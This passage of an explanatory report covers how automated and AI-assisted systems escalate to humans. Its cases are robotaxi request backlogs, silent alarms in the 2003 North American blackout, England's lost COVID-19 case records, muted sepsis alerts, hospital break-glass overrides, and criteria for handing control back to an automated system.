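In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a simple rule that sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when the agent running the grid did nothing, but in only 10 when a more capable agent ran it. The capable agent could often fix an overload, so the rule used up its limited number of alarms on problems that did not need a person. Adding a forecast of what would happen if another line failed raised the successes to 21 with the passive agent and 13 with the capable one. An alarm for a capable system therefore has to account for what the system can solve without help.

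The operator was simulated too. The attention budget was a number in the software, and no person received or acted on the alarms. The competition shows that developers can build agents that ration their warnings, but not whether 35 minutes is enough for a real operator or whether 1.5 alarms a day is the right limit.

Limiting the number of requests each machine can send would not have prevented the San Francisco backlog either. If each of the 829 cars had been allowed three requests, they could still have sent nearly 2,500 at once. The limit would have to apply to the whole fleet, with some way of deciding which cars could send requests.

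### Ways to relieve an overload

We can use the illustrative queue to roughly compare four remedies. In the table, 50 dark junctions generate the 100 extra requests a minute, and 20 of the 200 total requests are urgent because the car is blocking an emergency vehicle.

| Remedy | Effect during the power cut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Group requests from the same junction | Demand falls from 200 to 110 a minute | One wrong answer affects about ten cars |
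| Rank requests by harm | Urgent requests get an answer almost at once | The backlog is just as large |
| Make one decision for the whole area | Demand falls to about 100 a minute | The decision may not suit every junction |
| Add 30 agents after ten minutes | The queue stops growing | 600 requests are still waiting |

*Grouping* works here if an agent's answer that a signal is dark remains valid for five minutes. Fifty junctions then need only ten answers a minute. Grouping doesn't change the average number of cars that receive a wrong answer, because agents make a tenth as many mistakes and each mistake affects ten times as many cars. But ten cars in a row would make the same mistake at the same junction, which may be more dangerous than ten isolated mistakes. The shared answer should therefore cover only the state of the signal, and each car should still check for pedestrians and crossing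 traffic.

Ranking requests by urgency helps the ambulance even if the company can't reduce demand. After ten minutes, an ordinary request would wait 5 minutes instead of 4.3, a small delay that is worth accepting to move the urgent cars first. But it is hard to tell which cars are urgent, because a car may detect a siren but can't detect that a fire engine will need its street in three minutes. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their notices to avoid an area. At the hearing, the company's representative could not commit to this.

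Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considers the management of requests a wider weakness in the industry. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also describes Waymo cars blocking one another. An agent who answered their requests in order of arrival might tell a trapped car to go while the car in front of it was still waiting, so the company needs to treat the fleet as one system and free the cars in the right order.

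Making one decision for many cases removes most of the extra work if the requests have a common cause and somebody recognises it early. Waymo's new blackout setting and Michigan's pause are both examples. On 20 December, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. The company told the hearing that it wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. It could have set a limit in advance, such as stopping new trips whenever the wait for an answer stayed above two minutes for five minutes, so that staff didn't need to predict when power would return.

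Waymo has since paused service across a region before a surge of requests could begin. On 18 November 2026, it paused service in San Francisco after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused rides across the Bay Area because forecasters expected storms (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Passengers lose their rides even if the storm is mild. That may be acceptable for a taxi service when riders have alternatives, but a hospital or power grid can't shut down for a week.

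*Reserve staff* are useful when the requests have nothing in common, since neither grouping nor a regional decision would help much. But enough of them have to arrive early. In the example, 30 extra agents would only match the new demand, so the backlog would stay at 600 cars. With 60, the team could clear it in another ten minutes. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

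Waymo's agents answer requests from all its cities, which makes a surge in one city easier to handle. But a blackout in San Francisco could also delay a car in Phoenix, unless the company keeps some agents free for other cities.

All four remedies shorten the wait for at least some cars. Designers can also make waiting less harmful. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a driverless Aurora truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the same US senator in a letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. A queue should drop each of those requests as soon as the car resolves it, so that agents don't spend 30 seconds on a car that has already left.

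Smith argues that a car should not count as fully self-sufficient while it waits if it pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not. Pulling over is harder in a gridlocked city than on an open road, so the car may have to pull over before it reaches the junction. For example, once Waymo has marked an area as blacked out, a car with a predicted four-minute wait could look for a parking space a street earlier and send its request from there.

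## When the system fails to ask for help

A long queue of requests is easy to notice. Under-triggering is harder to spot, because a system that should have asked for help can look exactly like one that doesn't need any. It has four main causes, and any of them could have let the outbreak agency's epidemiologist sleep through the network fault:

| Cause | How it could happen at the agency |
|---|---|
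| The system does not detect the gap | All 40 laboratories send a file, but half the rows are missing |
| The model is wrongly confident | A model fills in the missing results and gives a low count with a narrow range |
| Someone or something suppresses the warning | A technician turns off paging during maintenance and forgets to turn it back on |
| The warning system has failed | The program that sends the pages has crashed |

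Each cause needs its own remedy. A second pager can help if the paging program crashes, but a system that never detects the gap in its data needs a better data check. The X-ray network that mistook a collapsed lung for pneumonia had high confidence in the wrong diagnosis.

The other three causes all played a part in the North American blackout of 2003, which involved no machine learning.

### A forgotten schedule

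On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada within seven minutes. It shut down 263 power plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The utility FirstEnergy ran the lines in northern Ohio where the trouble began. MISO, the regional coordinator, was supposed to monitor the wider area and warn FirstEnergy of problems.

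This timeline comes mainly from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the two governments' official report:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a result with too large an error |
| 13:07 | A MISO analyst has good results again, but has left the automatic schedule off |
| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio trips (switches off automatically) |
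| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:40 | MISO discovers that the estimator is not running on schedule |
| 14:54 | FirstEnergy's backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses the first of three major lines |
| 15:08 | FirstEnergy's computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The second line trips |
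| 15:41 | The third line trips, and MISO's analysis works again when run by hand |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff about the alarms |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools are back on their automatic schedule |
| 16:06 | Another major line trips and the blackout begins to spread |

MISO's estimator normally ran every five minutes, and its results fed a second program that checked whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or generator. At 12:15 the estimator still listed one line as working when it was out of service, because nobody had linked that line's status to the software. The analyst turned off the five-minute schedule while he looked for the problem. He corrected the line's status and ran both programs successfully by hand, then went to lunch without turning the schedule back on.

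When MISO restored the schedule at about 14:40, the estimator failed again for a similar reason. It wrongly listed the line in southern Ohio as working. At 15:09 an operator told the engineer that the listing was correct, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to find a solution on that basis before a phone call to the neighbouring coordinator revealed the error.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force considered the tools effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report by the grid body NERC, states that the second program did not work properly on its automatic schedule until after the blackout.

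MISO's staff knew they had a problem for much of that time. They didn't know during the 93 minutes between 13:07 and 14:40, because the estimator wasn't running and so produced no bad results. An alert after three missed runs would have warned them by about 13:22.

That alert might not have prevented the blackout. If the schedule had been on, the estimator would probably have failed soon after the line tripped at 14:02. The repair that began at 14:40 took 61 minutes, so the same work begun at 14:05 would have finished at about 15:06, just after FirstEnergy lost its first major line. But MISO's software couldn't recognise that loss either, so the estimator might well have failed a third time. The software showed that some switches had changed but didn't link them to a line, and MISO staff learned of the trip only when they reviewed the log that evening.

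MISO had another tool for watching key parts of the grid, but it relied on an outage list that some companies updated only once a day. NERC concluded that with current information, the tool could have identified a dangerous potential overload by 15:10. MISO phoned FirstEnergy about that overload at 15:36. The tool had been running on old data all afternoon, and its output did not make that clear.

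### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing a single event, and new events piled up behind it. When the main server failed at 14:41, the software automatically moved to the backup server. A backup server protects against a broken computer, but this one received the stalled program along with the rest of the software, and it failed too.

When the servers failed, the computer system paged FirstEnergy's computer staff but not the operators who were relying on it to run the grid. The staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running. They had not told the operators about the failure, and they did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving again.

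The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was stable. According to NERC, more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm program. The official timeline shows 88 minutes between the last alarm and the conversation with the computer staff. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have arrived in that time.

A timer could have detected that the alarms had stopped. Suppose routine alarms arrive at random, averaging 60 every 90 minutes. A timer that warned operators after 10 minutes without an alarm would give about one false warning a day. Setting it to 15 minutes would reduce this to about one every three weeks and would still have warned FirstEnergy's operators at about 14:29. Real alarms come in bursts and are probably rarer at night, so the control room would need to set the limit from its own records.

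The operators had other clues. Charts on the control room wall normally showed several measurements as moving lines. While the servers were down, the pens drew a flat line at the last valid value, and there is no indication that any operator noticed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned to say that a shared line had tripped and come back. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. A nuclear plant later called twice about voltage spikes.

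Independent information helped child-welfare hotline workers in Pennsylvania catch wrong scores. FirstEnergy's operators also had independent information, but they gave more weight to their screens, which showed no alarms. It could have helped to require operators to check the equipment's status directly before dismissing an outside report that conflicted with the control room's data.

The failure would have been much less serious if the operators had known about it. The rest of the system was still collecting valid measurements, so they could have checked the displays by hand. NERC concluded that they could then have found the first line outage shortly after 15:05, which would have left them about 40 minutes to act. By 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout, and even that may have been too late.

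These conclusions depend on the investigators' judgement of what well-informed operators would have done. The alarm failure was only one of several causes. All three major lines tripped because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and the first was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load.

### What the grid standard requires

NERC later wrote a standard, TOP-010-1, that deals with several of these failures. It requires transmission operators such as FirstEnergy, and the organisations that balance supply and demand, to have a procedure with criteria for judging the quality of their data, a way of showing that quality to operators, and a list of actions for when poor data affect a real-time assessment. For example, a flag might change colour when a reading has not updated in time.

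The wording on those actions became weaker. NERC's draft *TOP-010-1* (2015) referred to actions to "resolve" data problems, while the later text says "address". The change is understandable, since a control room can't repair another company's meter. But under the later wording, an operator who reports a bad reading to a neighbouring company has addressed the problem even if the reading stays wrong.

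Transmission operators must also judge the quality of their analysis, for instance by checking how far the estimator's results differ from the measurements. This requirement covers problems like the result MISO's estimator produced at 12:15.

Another requirement is an *alarm process monitor*, which tells the operators when the alarm program has failed. NERC explains that the drafters removed the word "independent" from an earlier draft's description of the monitor. The monitor can be part of the same computer system as long as it doesn't fail at the same time as the alarm program. A monitor on FirstEnergy's main server would have had 27 minutes to warn the operators before the server itself failed.

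The latest version of the standard appears to be NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*. NERC's technical explanation dates from April 2020, so anyone who has to comply should check for later changes. Companies can use logs, printouts or system specifications to show that they have a monitor. Specifications are weak evidence because they describe how the monitor should work and don't show that anyone has tested it.

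NERC's companion standard, *IRO-018-1(i)*, also requires reliability coordinators to have an alarm process monitor. MISO was a reliability coordinator in 2003.

A forgotten schedule could still go undetected under these requirements. An alarm process monitor covers only the alarm program, and criteria for judging results are little help when there are no results. The separate rule requiring a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes is more useful. Under that rule, MISO's next assessment after 13:07 would have been due by 13:37, about an hour before anyone noticed the problem.

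### England's missing COVID-19 cases

Public Health England, the national health agency at the time, collected positive COVID-19 tests and passed them to the contact-tracing service. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, 15,841 cases, or 15 to 20 per cent of all cases in that period, went missing in a file transfer.

Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, explain that Public Health England used an old Excel file format limited to 65,536 rows, so the transfer lost any cases beyond that. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, instead describe data files that failed to import, and count 15,861 affected records. In either case, nobody discovered the loss for about a week.

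The published figures did not look obviously wrong. They averaged 4,853 cases a day in the week before the missing cases were discovered. When PHE added those cases, the figures jumped to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October. They averaged 11,814 over the next seven days, so the epidemic had been growing while the published count seemed fairly steady.

The outbreak agency's 80 per cent rule could miss a truncated file, because every laboratory might still have sent one. A better check is to have the sender state how many rows the file should contain. If a laboratory service sends 70,000 rows and the receiving system loads only 65,536, the system should stop the transfer and call someone about the missing 4,464. A file that ends at exactly row 65,536 should also raise suspicion.

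Patients still received their results and the usual advice to isolate, but their contacts heard later than they should have. Tracers finished with the affected cases a median of six days after the test, compared with three days for other cases, and reached 51 per cent of the patients' contacts instead of 58 per cent.

At the time, the opposition Labour Party estimated that up to 48,000 contacts had gone untraced (Pulse, *Nearly 50k Covid contacts untraced amid PHE ‘technical issue’*). The affected patients eventually named about 37,000 contacts. The two figures are compatible because a fifth of the patients never completed contact tracing.

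### Two estimates of the harm

Fetzer and Graeber compared 315 local areas, some of which happened to have many more late cases than others. Their *difference-in-differences* method measures how much more the epidemic grew after the fault in the badly affected areas than in the others, allowing for differences that already existed. They estimated about 127,000 to 185,000 additional infections and about 1,500 to 2,000 additional deaths.

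Findlater and colleagues instead followed individuals. They compared 15,285 affected cases with 43,742 others from the same days, and traced infections among their contacts and their contacts' contacts. The second group of contacts was the most likely to suffer from the delay, because people who didn't know they had been exposed could go on to infect them:

| Outcome among contacts' contacts | Delayed cases | Other cases |
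|---|---|---|
| Infected, all contacts (%) | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Infected, outside the household (%) | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Admitted to hospital (%) | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Died within 60 days | 1 of 6,045 | 7 of 21,201 |

Only the difference outside the household was statistically significant. If the delay caused all the extra infections outside households in both groups of contacts, it caused about 90 of the infections in these records. Fetzer and Graeber's lower estimate works out at eight additional infections for every missing case.

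The methods measure different things, which explains some of the gap. Findlater and colleagues could count only contacts whom patients named, so a stranger infected on a bus would not appear in their data. They also followed no more than three generations of cases. Deaths were so few that their result is compatible with anything from a large fall in the death rate to a fourfold rise. Most of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which had replaced PHE.

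Fetzer and Graeber's method can count infections among strangers and in later generations of spread, but it can also attribute to the fault infections that had another local cause. Cases were already rising quickly in parts of England. The researchers checked their result in many ways, including by comparing areas with similar earlier trends, but they still advise against taking the size of the effect at face value. The fault probably caused some additional infections, but the evidence does not support a precise number, and 127,000 looks high because the people directly affected had outcomes so similar to everyone else's.

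### Muted sepsis alerts

Sometimes the system detects a problem, but a setting prevents the alert from reaching anyone. Hospitals often let staff mute an alert for several hours because most alerts are false.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated the effect with the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, using records of 31,951 hospital stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes without showing the scores to doctors or nurses. The researchers counted a score of 25 or more out of 100 as an alert.

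Researchers tested a sepsis model by taking the highest score from the previous two hours, for each hour of a patient's stay, and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC was 62 per cent, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they muted the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 53 per cent, close to chance.

The paper also reports an AUROC of 86 per cent, but this is not comparable with the muted result. It comes from a different method that uses each patient's highest score, which the researchers argue makes the model look better than it is.

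Timing helps to explain the drop. The model reached the alert threshold most often in the first two hours of a stay, and 72 per cent of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. Suppose a patient arrives at 6 p.m. and triggers a false alert at 7 p.m., which mutes the model until 3 a.m. If the patient starts to worsen at midnight, the score may rise from 30 to 60 without anyone receiving an alert.

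The simulation may exaggerate the danger. It muted the model after every alert, including correct ones, whereas a nurse might mute it only after alerts that seemed false. After a correct alert, staff may already be treating the patient, so missing the next one matters less. The study is also a preprint from one health system, and it used a version of the model not adjusted for local patients.

Muting alerts for a fixed time is a crude way to save staff attention. A hospital could let an alert through if the patient's score has risen by, say, 20 points since someone muted the alerts. It could also record muted alerts and count how many of the patients they concerned later developed sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues did not test either idea.

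### Heartbeats and test faults

Designers can also monitor the warning system itself. A *heartbeat* is a message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the messages stop, the receiver raises an alarm. A *watchdog* is a timer that the component has to keep resetting. If the time runs out, the watchdog raises an alarm or restarts the component.

Suppose the outbreak agency's paging program sends a heartbeat every minute, and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. As with the test on the junction's meters, waiting for three misses in a row would reduce false alarms, in this case from about 14 a day to about one every two years. The receiver would still detect a crash within about three minutes. On a real network, losses often come in clusters, which would cause more false alarms.

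A heartbeat can also give false reassurance. FirstEnergy's diagnostics correctly showed that the alarm program was running at 15:08, but the program was not producing alarms. A heartbeat that meant only "this program is running" might have continued all afternoon. A heartbeat is safer if the program sends it only after it has finished processing an event.

A *test fault* checks more of the chain. The operator feeds in a fault with a known correct response and checks that the response arrives. FirstEnergy could have simulated a switch opening every five minutes and had a separate program check that the alarm reached the operators' screens. The first test after the alarms froze would have failed by about 14:20. The separate program should remove each successful test alarm and alert the operators only when one is missing, so that the tests don't distract them.

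Test faults work for the other causes too, but they have to enter the system in the right place:

- For lost records, PHE could have put a fictitious patient in the last row of every file and checked that the patient reached the contact-tracing system. A fictitious patient in the first row would have arrived safely even when thousands of real ones did not.
- For a wrongly confident model, the hospital could regularly submit X-rays of collapsed lungs and count how many the system passes to a doctor. This tests only the unfamiliar conditions that someone has thought to include.
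- For suppressed warnings, the outbreak agency could send a test page every evening and require the epidemiologist to acknowledge it. If she doesn't, the system pages a colleague.

Each test should start as early in the chain as possible and end with the person who needs the warning. A test that runs only from the alarm program to the paging program would miss a broken data feed or a change in the epidemiologist's phone number.

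### Monitors that fail together

Adding a second monitor helps most if the two fail for different reasons. If each monitor misses 5 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose both rely on one data feed, which is down 3 per cent of the time, and neither can detect anything without it. The chance that both miss a fault is:

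0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0025 = 0.032, or 3.2 per cent

That is about 13 times as high. Once the monitors share a feed, improving the feed does much more good than adding another monitor:

| Arrangement | Faults that every monitor misses (%) |
|---|---|
| Two monitors with separate, reliable feeds | 0.25 |
| Two monitors, shared feed down 3% of the time | 3.2 |
| Three monitors, shared feed down 3% of the time | 3.0 |
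| Two monitors, shared feed down 1% of the time | 1.2 |

The calculation assumes that the feed is no more likely to fail during a fault than at any other time. This is often untrue in a crisis, since a storm that brings down power lines may also cut the communication links. If the feed is down during 30 per cent of storm faults, the monitors miss slightly more than 30 per cent of them, even if they miss very few on calm days. An average over the whole year would hide this higher miss rate.

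Besides a feed, two monitors can share a server, a power supply, a software update or a technician who turns both off for maintenance. On the day of the blackout, AEP's control room monitored FirstEnergy's grid more independently than the backup server did, because AEP had its own alarms and its own measurements at its end of the shared line.

A monitor can fail, and so can a second monitor added to watch it. The last one in the chain should therefore be very simple and should not depend on people noticing that something is missing, which FirstEnergy's operators failed to do for nearly an hour and a half. The outbreak agency could use a battery-powered light at the duty desk that stays green while heartbeats arrive, and turns red and sounds a buzzer when they stop.

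## Who may override, what is recorded and how control returns

When the light on the outbreak agency's duty desk turns red, somebody needs the authority to act immediately. The agency must also be able to find out afterwards what that person did and decide when the automated system can take over again.

For the epidemiologist's access to patients' names and addresses, a complete break-glass procedure would have seven parts:

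| Part | Rule at the agency |
|---|---|
| Named roles | Only the epidemiologist on duty and her deputy may use the override |
| Stated reason | She selects the outbreak and writes a sentence explaining what she needs |
| Limited scope | She sees names and addresses for this infection, but no other medical history |
| Automatic expiry | Her access ends after four hours unless she renews it |
| Notification | The privacy officer receives a message immediately |
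| Log | The system records every patient file she opens |
| Later review | Within a week, the privacy officer compares the log with the outbreak file |

Automatic expiry needs care when a system has handed a decision to a person. If the epidemiologist's access to names expires at 3 a.m., she can ask for it again. But if her control of the alert expired then, the system would start deciding again with data from 20 laboratories still missing. The timer on her control should instead page a second person and leave the system in its fallback state.

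### Acting first or asking first

This procedure lets the epidemiologist act first and explain later. Under *prior approval*, a supervisor would have to agree before she saw any names. That would prevent some misuse, but it would also delay everyone with a good reason to see the names, especially if the supervisor was asleep.

Hospitals usually let staff act first. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, Hystad (2014) writes that health care allows access in case of doubt, while other safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling and nuclear plants, refuse it. The drawback, according to *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, is that every employee trained to respond to medical emergencies can open confidential data, even without a medical reason.

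Suppose hospital staff break the glass to open patient records 1,000 times a year, 20 of them without a good reason. Requiring prior approval would stop 15 of those 20, but the ten-minute wait would harm five patients who needed urgent treatment. Most hospitals would probably accept 15 breaches of privacy to avoid harming five patients. If each improper override released a dangerous drug instead of a record, they could easily decide to require prior approval.

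Later review also can't undo a breach. Noer Alassia, Benítez and colleagues point out in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* that a patient's confidentiality can't be restored once lost, and that auditing takes a lot of staff time. A compromise is to grant access at once and notify a supervisor, who can withdraw it within minutes. This limits how many files a dishonest user can open and doesn't delay honest users.

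### What access logs reveal

Letting people act first depends on somebody checking afterwards. The hospital in Porto had authorised 11 doctors to open genetic reports without seeing the break-glass warning. Farinha and colleagues describe a weekly email to superiors that summarised other users' attempts to open the reports.

Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted 5,608 access attempts by users outside the authorised group between May 2009 and December 2012. The users went ahead in 3,071 cases (55 per cent) and gave up in the rest.

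These figures may overstate how many views the warning prevented. In 93 per cent of the abandoned attempts, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the button for backing out. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that some users may have mistaken the warning for an error and restarted. Views by unauthorised users also rose, from about 47 a month before the override existed to about 70 afterwards, although the hospital had nearly three times as many genetic reports by then.

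In 525 cases, the user's stated reason was that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. One user gave that reason 124 times, and another wrote 131 times that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. These users seem to have needed the reports regularly, which is a reason to review who is authorised. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest that the law behind the restriction may not match how hospitals work.

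Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the log of a hospital records system in Norway and concluded that staff used its exception mechanisms too often for them to count as exceptions. In one month, 43 per cent of the 12,258 users invoked the exception, and they opened about 54 per cent of 99,352 patients' records that way. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons recorded in it were uninformative.

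From July 2013, the system at Hospital Italiano, the main hospital in the Buenos Aires study, opened a patient's record without requiring a justification if the user met certain criteria, such as having treated the patient in the previous 180 days. Other users had to select or write a justification. In the first year, about 15 per cent of 20.5 million accesses needed one.

Even at one minute for each case, reviewing everything would have been practical only in Porto:

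| Hospital system | Exceptions a month | Time to review them all (hours a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Porto, genetic reports | 70 | 1 |
| Buenos Aires, all records | About 257,000 | 4,300 |
| Central Norway, all records | More than 295,000 | 4,900 |

The Norwegian hospitals would have needed about 30 full-time reviewers. Eight years later, Hystad surveyed users and system managers, drew reports from one hospital trust's database, and found little improvement. Staff still relied heavily on exceptions to keep patients safe, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs.

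Requiring a reason also achieves little if the system accepts any answer. In Buenos Aires, 52 per cent of the free-text justifications were nonsense or unclear acronyms. Use of the free-text option fell sharply in the second half of the year. Noer Alassia and colleagues think many users had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks and which the system did not verify.

The other half of the free text was useful. Nutrition staff, referrals and billing accounted for 43 per cent of it, and the hospital planned to add rules so that these users would no longer need an exception. It also planned to restrict normal access to family doctors and registered care teams, and to keep a separate button for emergencies. This order is sensible because reviewers can examine the remaining exceptions properly only when there are few of them.

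Until then, a hospital could review a random sample. If 1 per cent of 295,000 exceptions were improper, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. That would reveal a problem, but reviewers would find only about three of the 2,950 improper accesses. To find more, they could look for warning signs, such as a user opening the record of someone with the same surname.

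### Overrides that clinics did not know about

Even a small number of overrides may go unreviewed. In My Health Record, Australia's national system of online health summaries, patients can restrict access with a code, and an emergency function lets health workers override it. The law permits this if they reasonably believe it is necessary to reduce or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety and they cannot reasonably obtain the patient's consent. They may also use it to deal with a serious threat to public health or safety. A forgotten code does not count as an emergency.

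In June 2024 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, published *My Health Record Emergency Access*, a report on how 150 general practice clinics and 150 pharmacies used the emergency access function. The OAIC selected only organisations that had used it at least once in 2022, according to the system's data. Of the 222 that answered the relevant question, 145 (65 per cent) said they had not used it that year, and only 37 (16.67 per cent) reported the correct number of uses.

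The central log worked because it recorded each use of the function automatically and notified the agency that runs the system, but clinics and pharmacies kept poor records of their own. Only 28 per cent of respondents said they recorded each use, and fewer than 13 per cent reviewed the access logs. When OAIC compared the local records with the central log, all but one appeared to be incomplete. The volume of work does not explain these gaps, since general practice clinics used the function only 846 times nationally in 2022 and pharmacies 1,597 times.

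Even among the 89 organisations with a policy on keeping these records, almost half said they kept none.

This does not show that most of the overrides were improper. The person who completed the survey may not have known that a colleague had a good reason to use the function. Only 14 organisations (5 per cent) gave no lawful reason. However, 65 cited the patient's consent, which can make access lawful but does not make it an emergency. A patient who can consent can usually also provide the code, so some staff may have used the override as a shortcut.

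Misuse also went unreported. Sixteen organisations said they had identified actual or possible misuse, which they were legally required to report to both OAIC and the agency that runs the system. Six said they had told the agency and five said they had told OAIC. OAIC could confirm only three of those five reports.

The results may not apply to hospitals, since the sample excluded public hospitals and deliberately included some organisations with a high privacy risk. For clinics and pharmacies, though, the remedy is fairly simple. The agency already has a complete list of overrides. It could send each organisation its own list every month and ask for the reason for each entry, so that nobody would have to remember to start a record during an emergency.

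### A medicine cabinet at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, an override at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, unlocked an automated dispensing cabinet and released a drug. The cabinet stores medicines and does not use machine learning. A pharmacist normally reviews an order before a nurse takes the medicine, but the override lets a nurse skip that review when waiting could harm the patient.

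The patient was alert and had asked for something to relieve anxiety before a scan. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which contains a federal inspection report and the hospital's response, gives the times:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:47 p.m. | A doctor's order for Versed, a sedative, enters the system |
| 2:49 p.m. | A pharmacist verifies the order |
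| 2:59 p.m. | A nurse uses the override and takes out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles |
| 3:29 p.m. | Staff call a rapid response team for the patient |

The error was fatal. WBIR, a local television station, reports that the nurse told investigators she could not find Versed in the cabinet, so she used the override, typed "VE" and chose the first medicine on the list. Versed is a brand name, but the cabinet was searching by generic name, so it displayed vecuronium. A red box on the screen warned that the override was for urgent orders, and the vial's cap warned that the drug was a paralysing agent. The nurse told inspectors that she read the mixing instructions but did not check the name again, and nobody monitored the patient after the injection.

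The override let the nurse take a paralysing drug that no doctor had ordered for the patient. It saved no time on the pharmacist's review, because a pharmacist had approved the correct drug ten minutes earlier.

At a state nursing board hearing in 2021, the nurse testified that staff used overrides every day at the time because problems with the hospital's new records system were delaying access to medicines. The federal timeline shows that the pharmacist verified the order quickly, but not when Versed became available under the patient's name at that cabinet, so it neither confirms nor refutes this testimony. The inspectors cited a more general concern from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, that hospital staff sometimes use overrides without an order or in anticipation of one.

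If overrides were as common as the nurse testified, staff would often have seen the red warning when nothing was wrong. They would have had little reason to read it, much as users in Buenos Aires learned to click through the request for a justification. The nurse's own override fits this explanation, because a patient's anxiety before a scan was not the kind of emergency it was meant for.

The cabinet recorded the override to the minute, but staff did not document the drug in the patient's chart. A hospital official told the inspectors that everyone had been focused on resuscitation. An automatic log is valuable because staff may not keep records during an emergency. But this log could only help explain the death afterwards, which is why a check on a dangerous drug has to work before the cabinet opens.

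The hospital removed vecuronium from the override list on 1 March 2018. It left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because it judged that patients would face a greater risk if staff could not get it in an emergency. In November 2018, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services found that the hospital's earlier response did not sufficiently limit overrides of the controls on paralysing and other high-risk drugs. From that month, staff had to type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug in the cabinet and could no longer search for one by name.

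These changes limit what an override can release, which is probably more reliable than adding another warning. The cabinet could also compare the selected drug with the patient's current orders. In this case, it would have found an order for a sedative and none for a paralysing drug, and could have required a second nurse to confirm the choice. Emergencies would still need an exception, because a doctor may ask for rocuronium aloud before anyone can enter an order.

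### When the system can take over again

Emergency access can end as soon as the person has finished, but returning a decision to an automated system takes longer. The outbreak agency's network may be working again by morning, but the system may still not be ready to send alerts.

The first requirement for returning control is that the agency has restored the data, including the reports it missed. Suppose a model compares each night's count with the average for the previous seven nights. If the agency leaves the faulty night at 60 positives instead of correcting it to 120, the average will be almost nine too low for a week, and ordinary nights will look worse than they are.

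The late reports also need the right dates. When Public Health England added its missing COVID-19 cases in October 2020, the published daily count jumped. An automated system that resumed work at that point could have treated the added cases as a surge in infections.

Next, the agency should review the missed period. It can run the counting rule on the completed data and compare the results with the epidemiologist's decisions. If the rule would have sent an alert that she did not send, hospitals may need a late warning. If she withdrew an alert by hand, somebody has to make sure the system doesn't resend it when it restarts.

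The system can then run in a *trial alongside the human*, making decisions that have no effect. The epidemiologist should record her own decision before she sees the system's, because people tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

A short trial can detect only serious faults. If the system agrees with her on 14 nights in a row, it could still disagree with her on up to 19 per cent of nights, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A hospital that makes thousands of decisions a day can detect much rarer faults. If doctors check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. The agency could make up for its lack of cases by replaying old nights, especially past outbreaks and the night of the fault itself.

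The system needs separate thresholds for leaving and resuming automatic operation. Larwood and colleagues suggest that this approach, called hysteresis, could stop a hospital's model from repeatedly handing over the same patient. It also works for a whole system.

Suppose the network is only partly repaired, and each laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of reporting on time, independently of the others. At least 32 of the 40 would then meet the deadline on about 59 per cent of nights. If 32 were the only threshold, control would switch roughly every second night, and the epidemiologist might easily lose track of whether the system was in control.

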